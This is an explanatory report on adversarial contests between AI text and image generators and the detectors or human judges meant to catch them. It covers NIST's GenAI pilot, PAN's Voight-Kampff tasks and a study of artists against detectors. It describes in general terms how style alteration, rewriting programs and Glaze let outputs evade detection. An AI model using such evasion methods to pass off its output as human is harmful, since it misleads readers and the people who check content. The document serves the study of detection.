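A watermark reader would give the same result for a correct proof and an incorrect one from the same model. SynthID-Text is designed to leave quality unchanged, so its presence can't indicate whether a passage is good. A signed record shows that a generator made a medical image, but not whether the anatomy is plausible. Detectors also don't measure whether a text is true, even when they correctly identify it as AI-generated.

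Under European law, whether AI-generated text must be labelled depends partly on whether someone takes responsibility for its content. Organisations that publish such text to inform the public about important matters generally have to label it. The European Commission explains that they don't have to if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

Readers may not make the same distinction. In Uuk's summary of a *Politico* article, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge cites evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI generated it. This may be reasonable for a picture presented as news, but it is less so for an article that an editor has checked.

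## Contests that set generators against detectors and judges

Adversarial testing can be a contest in which one side builds outputs meant to pass a check and the other side tries to catch them. Both sides can change their methods before the final scoring.

A contest's rules affect its result. Generator builders can keep the outputs that pass and drop the rest if they see every verdict, while having the last turn lets detector builders study the newest outputs before the final score. Two standing contests have different rules on these points, and neither has yet used people to detect AI text.

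### NIST's GenAI evaluation

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the United States government's measurement agency, began a pilot contest in April 2024. Generator teams received a topic and about 25 news articles, and their systems had to write a summary of up to 250 words that would pass for a person's. The only judges were the detector teams' programs, which saw only the summaries, including some written by people, and scored each one from 0 (human) to 1 (AI).

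*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes three detector rounds. The first used summaries that NIST had made with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The second added the generator teams' first entries, and the third added their second entries.

| Round | AI summaries | Human summaries | Outside detector teams | Detector entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 40 | 11 | 50 |
| 2 | 430 | 100 | 8 | 137 |
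| 3 | 1,503 | 180 | 6 | 161 |

By the third round, some generators evaded most detectors, and a few detectors detected nearly every generator. On one set of summaries, one detector entry had an AUROC of 0.22 and another had 0.997. In the most extreme pairing, the AUROC was 0.008, so the detector rated almost every AI summary as more human than almost every human one.

Detectors' scores generally rose from round to round, and Iyer and colleagues take this as a sign that the detectors improved. The scores may also have risen because the test sets differed and five of the 11 outside teams had left by the third round. Teams could also enter repeatedly and see their scores on the same summaries. One team made 92 entries in the third round, so some of its gains may have come from tuning to the test. Tuning can't explain the strongest result, because the team that achieved it entered only once in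 that round. Its detector had an AUROC above 0.996 on at least 26 of the 50 sets of AI summaries.

NIST has changed the rules for its 2026 text contest. Under the evaluation plan (NIST, 2026), it runs the detectors on its own computers, keeps the test texts secret and limits the number of entries. It also prefers generators that reduce detectors to guessing (an AUROC of 0.5) over those that push the AUROC below 0.5, because text that seems more human than real human writing isn't a faithful imitation.

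A new group of participants, the prompters, writes instructions for the generators. Some instructions call for accurate text and others for text that is misleading but believable. Detectors must also predict what share of the public would believe each text. People will rate how believable texts are to help check those predictions, but the plan does not have these raters say which texts are AI-written.

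Under the plan, both main phases would finish by the end of October. NIST later moved the dry run to September and October on its *GenAI* page for the contest, which gave no dates for the main phases. In late October, NIST was still saying the dry run would open soon, so the pilot's results remain the latest.

### The PAN and ELOQUENT contests

PAN, a long-running series of text forensics contests, and ELOQUENT, a group that evaluates language models, have run a joint contest every year since 2024. It is called "Voight-Kampff", after the test for artificial humans in *Blade Runner*. PAN's participants build detectors, and ELOQUENT's participants supply AI texts meant to evade detection.

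The first edition was easy for the detectors. PAN received 30 detectors and ELOQUENT received four entries, according to Webis' *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Authorship Verification* (2024). Each detector compared one human text with one AI text and had to identify which was which. The organisers made the 2025 edition harder by presenting one text at a time and adding newer models and more kinds of alteration.

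In *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) report results for 24 detectors. The best, from a team led by Macko, missed an average of 1.8% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 0.6% of human ones. Most others did much worse, and two-thirds of the entries did no better than a simple program the organisers had built, based only on how often words and short phrases appear. One detector wrongly flagged every human text and still scored 0.87 out of 1 overall, partly because most of the test texts were AI-written.

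ELOQUENT's texts were harder to detect than in 2024, when no generator consistently fooled the better detectors. Across the ten sets of 22 texts listed in the results, the average share that detectors missed ranged from 8% to 63%, and it exceeded 60% for the two hardest sets.

Detectors also wrongly flagged about 15% of the 22 human texts in this part of the test. Bevendorff and colleagues blame two texts, an extract from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models. But if every detector had flagged only those two, the rate would have been 9%, so some detectors must have flagged others as well.

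Some of the human texts came from older studies in which volunteers had tried to hide their personal style. Most detectors still recognised these as human. AI texts whose style the organisers had altered were much harder to classify, and changing the prompt alone got most texts of one kind past the detectors. The most effective alteration often badly damaged the text, which would make it less useful to a real opponent.

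This contest is less adaptive than NIST's pilot. PAN's teams submit finished software and ELOQUENT's submit finished texts, so each side learns mainly from the previous year's results. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes the 2025 edition as a test of how well detectors withstand unfamiliar alterations.

In PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, the organisers told the generators to imitate particular human authors and promised surprises in the test set, such as new models. The second-placed detector scored 0.974 overall, compared with 0.929 for the second-placed detector in 2025, although the two tests used different texts.

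*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a report by one entrant, shows how new material can make a detector's cues useless. In a related task, the team had found cues that separated the classes in its training material by more than 1.5 standard deviations. The cues tied to particular generators never appeared in new material, but measures of vocabulary and of how well a text compresses still worked. The team therefore used only features of this more general kind in the Voight-Kampff contest.

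### Artists and detectors judging the same pictures

An earlier study, *Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024), did include human experts. It used 280 artworks from 53 artists, in styles from anime to watercolour, and 350 matching images from five generators of the time, including Midjourney v6 and DALL-E 3.

The judges were 177 ordinary internet users, 3,803 professional artists, and 13 professional artists known for their experience in spotting AI images. Each saw 20 pictures. The researchers also ran five automatic detectors. Two detectors from academic research did little better than guessing. The other three were the commercial products Hive, Optic and Illuminarty.

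The researchers then altered the pictures. People judged only those altered with Glaze, a program that artists use to stop AI models from copying their style. The 13 experienced artists each judged 20 of these.

| | AI images flagged, unaltered | Human art flagged, unaltered | AI images flagged, with Glaze | Human art flagged, with Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 59% | 41% | – | – |
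| Professional artists | 75% | 24% | – | – |
| Experienced artists | 85% | 21% | 91% | 24% |
| Hive | 97% | 0% | 79% | 4% |
| Optic | 99% | 24% | 61% | 38% |
| Illuminarty | 95% | 67% | 90% | 59% |

These figures leave out "not sure" answers. On the unaltered pictures, d′ was about 0.5 for ordinary users, 1.4 for professional artists and 1.9 for the experienced ones.

Glaze greatly lowered the hit rates of Hive and Optic but not of the experienced artists, whose slightly higher rate on the Glaze pictures could easily be chance. All 13 artists used Glaze on their own work, so they knew what it looked like. Among the other alterations, random noise cut Optic's hit rate to 53% and Illuminarty's to 61%, but Hive's only to 89%. Changes calculated to mislead image-recognition software cut Optic's to 80% and barely affected Illuminarty's. Heavy compression did little harm to any of the detectors.

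The experienced artists' main weakness was false alarms, because they took human mistakes for signs of AI. They attributed one human painting of a moonlit bedroom to AI because the shadow of a window latch was slightly out of place. They also caught only 65% of the images from Adobe Firefly, the newest major generator, compared with at least 87% for each of the other four. Ha and colleagues suggest that the artists had learned the flaws of the more popular generators, but the Firefly figure seems to rest on only about 23 verdicts.

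The researchers also combined Hive with one experienced artist per picture and took the more confident verdict whenever the two disagreed. On Glaze pictures, this raised accuracy from 87.1% for Hive alone to 92.5%, and cut the share of AI images missed from 20% to 9%. On unaltered pictures, it lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 92.2%, because the artist sometimes overruled Hive with a false alarm.

Ha and colleagues conclude that a mixed team gives the best combination of accuracy and robustness. By their own figures, the team would beat Hive only if slightly more than half of the pictures had been altered with Glaze. A competition organiser who expects few altered entries would do better with Hive alone, perhaps calling in an artist when a picture looks altered.

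Nobody in this study was trying to fool the artists. The makers of Glaze designed it to confuse AI models, and the researchers did not change any picture in response to an artist's verdict. The artists' good results on pictures treated with Glaze therefore don't show how well they would judge pictures from a generator adapted to fool them.

### Testing a panel against an adaptive generator

No one appears to have tested a panel of experts against a generator trained on the panel's own verdicts. Russell's guidebook experiment came closest, but its generator learned only from the judges' written cues. The same five people supplied the cues and judged the results, so the experiment could not show whether other judges would have done as well.

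A fuller test would need two groups of judges:

1. The organisers recruit people with similar experience and divide them at random. Both groups judge outputs from an ordinary generator mixed with genuine items, which gives each group a baseline hit rate and false alarm rate.
2. The first group writes down its cues and explains its verdicts. The second group's cues and verdicts stay secret.
3. A separate team adapts the generator to the first group, using its cues and its verdicts on each new batch. The organisers fix the number of attempts in advance and check that the outputs are still good enough to use.
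4. The second group judges the adapted outputs, mixed with new genuine items and new outputs from the ordinary generator.
5. The second group learns the answers, and the organisers test it again on further adapted outputs to see how much of its accuracy returns.

The ordinary outputs in step 4 are a control. If the second group does worse on them too, the cause may be tiredness or a change in its criterion.

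Suppose both groups start with a hit rate of 95%, and adaptation cuts the first group's to 40%. If the second group stays near 95%, the generator has mostly learned the first group's personal habits, and an institution could protect itself by changing its judges periodically. If the second group also falls to 40%, both groups rely on the same cues, which no longer work, and new judges with the same background would not help. The organisers would also have to compare false alarm rates, because judges who expect trickery may keep their hit rate up by flagging everything.

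### How many fakes a test needs

Russell's panel caught all 30 of the articles written with the guidebook, but a perfect score on 30 fakes is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true miss rate is m and the verdicts are independent, the chance of catching all n fakes is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 10%, the chance of catching all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The usual upper limit is the miss rate that would produce a perfect score 5% of the time:

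m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 fakes this gives 9.5%, so a panel with no misses could still be missing nearly one fake in ten.

| Fakes tested, all caught | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The difference between a 10% and a 1% miss rate matters most against an opponent who can try repeatedly. In ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 65% at the higher rate and about 10% at the lower. But a test with 300 fakes and 300 genuine articles would cost about $8,400 at the $14 per article that Russell's team paid for five verdicts, not including spending on the generator.

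Testing more fakes doesn't make up for having few judges. One of Russell's five judges went from catching nearly every AI article to catching none. By the same formula, if a test of five judges finds no such drop, up to 45% of similar judges could still be vulnerable to one.

### Opponents outside the test

Even a large test covers only the opponents that took part. One generator that gets past a panel proves that the panel can be fooled, but a panel that catches every generator in a test may still fail against one with a larger budget, a newer model or a different method. The test also can't show how often real opponents try as hard as the contestants did, so an institution can't use the result to forecast how many fakes it will miss.

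The choice of opponents can determine whether a contest reveals a detector's weakness. The detector that won the 2025 PAN contest missed 42% of the texts altered by one rewriting program, but none of the organisers' other alterations affected it.
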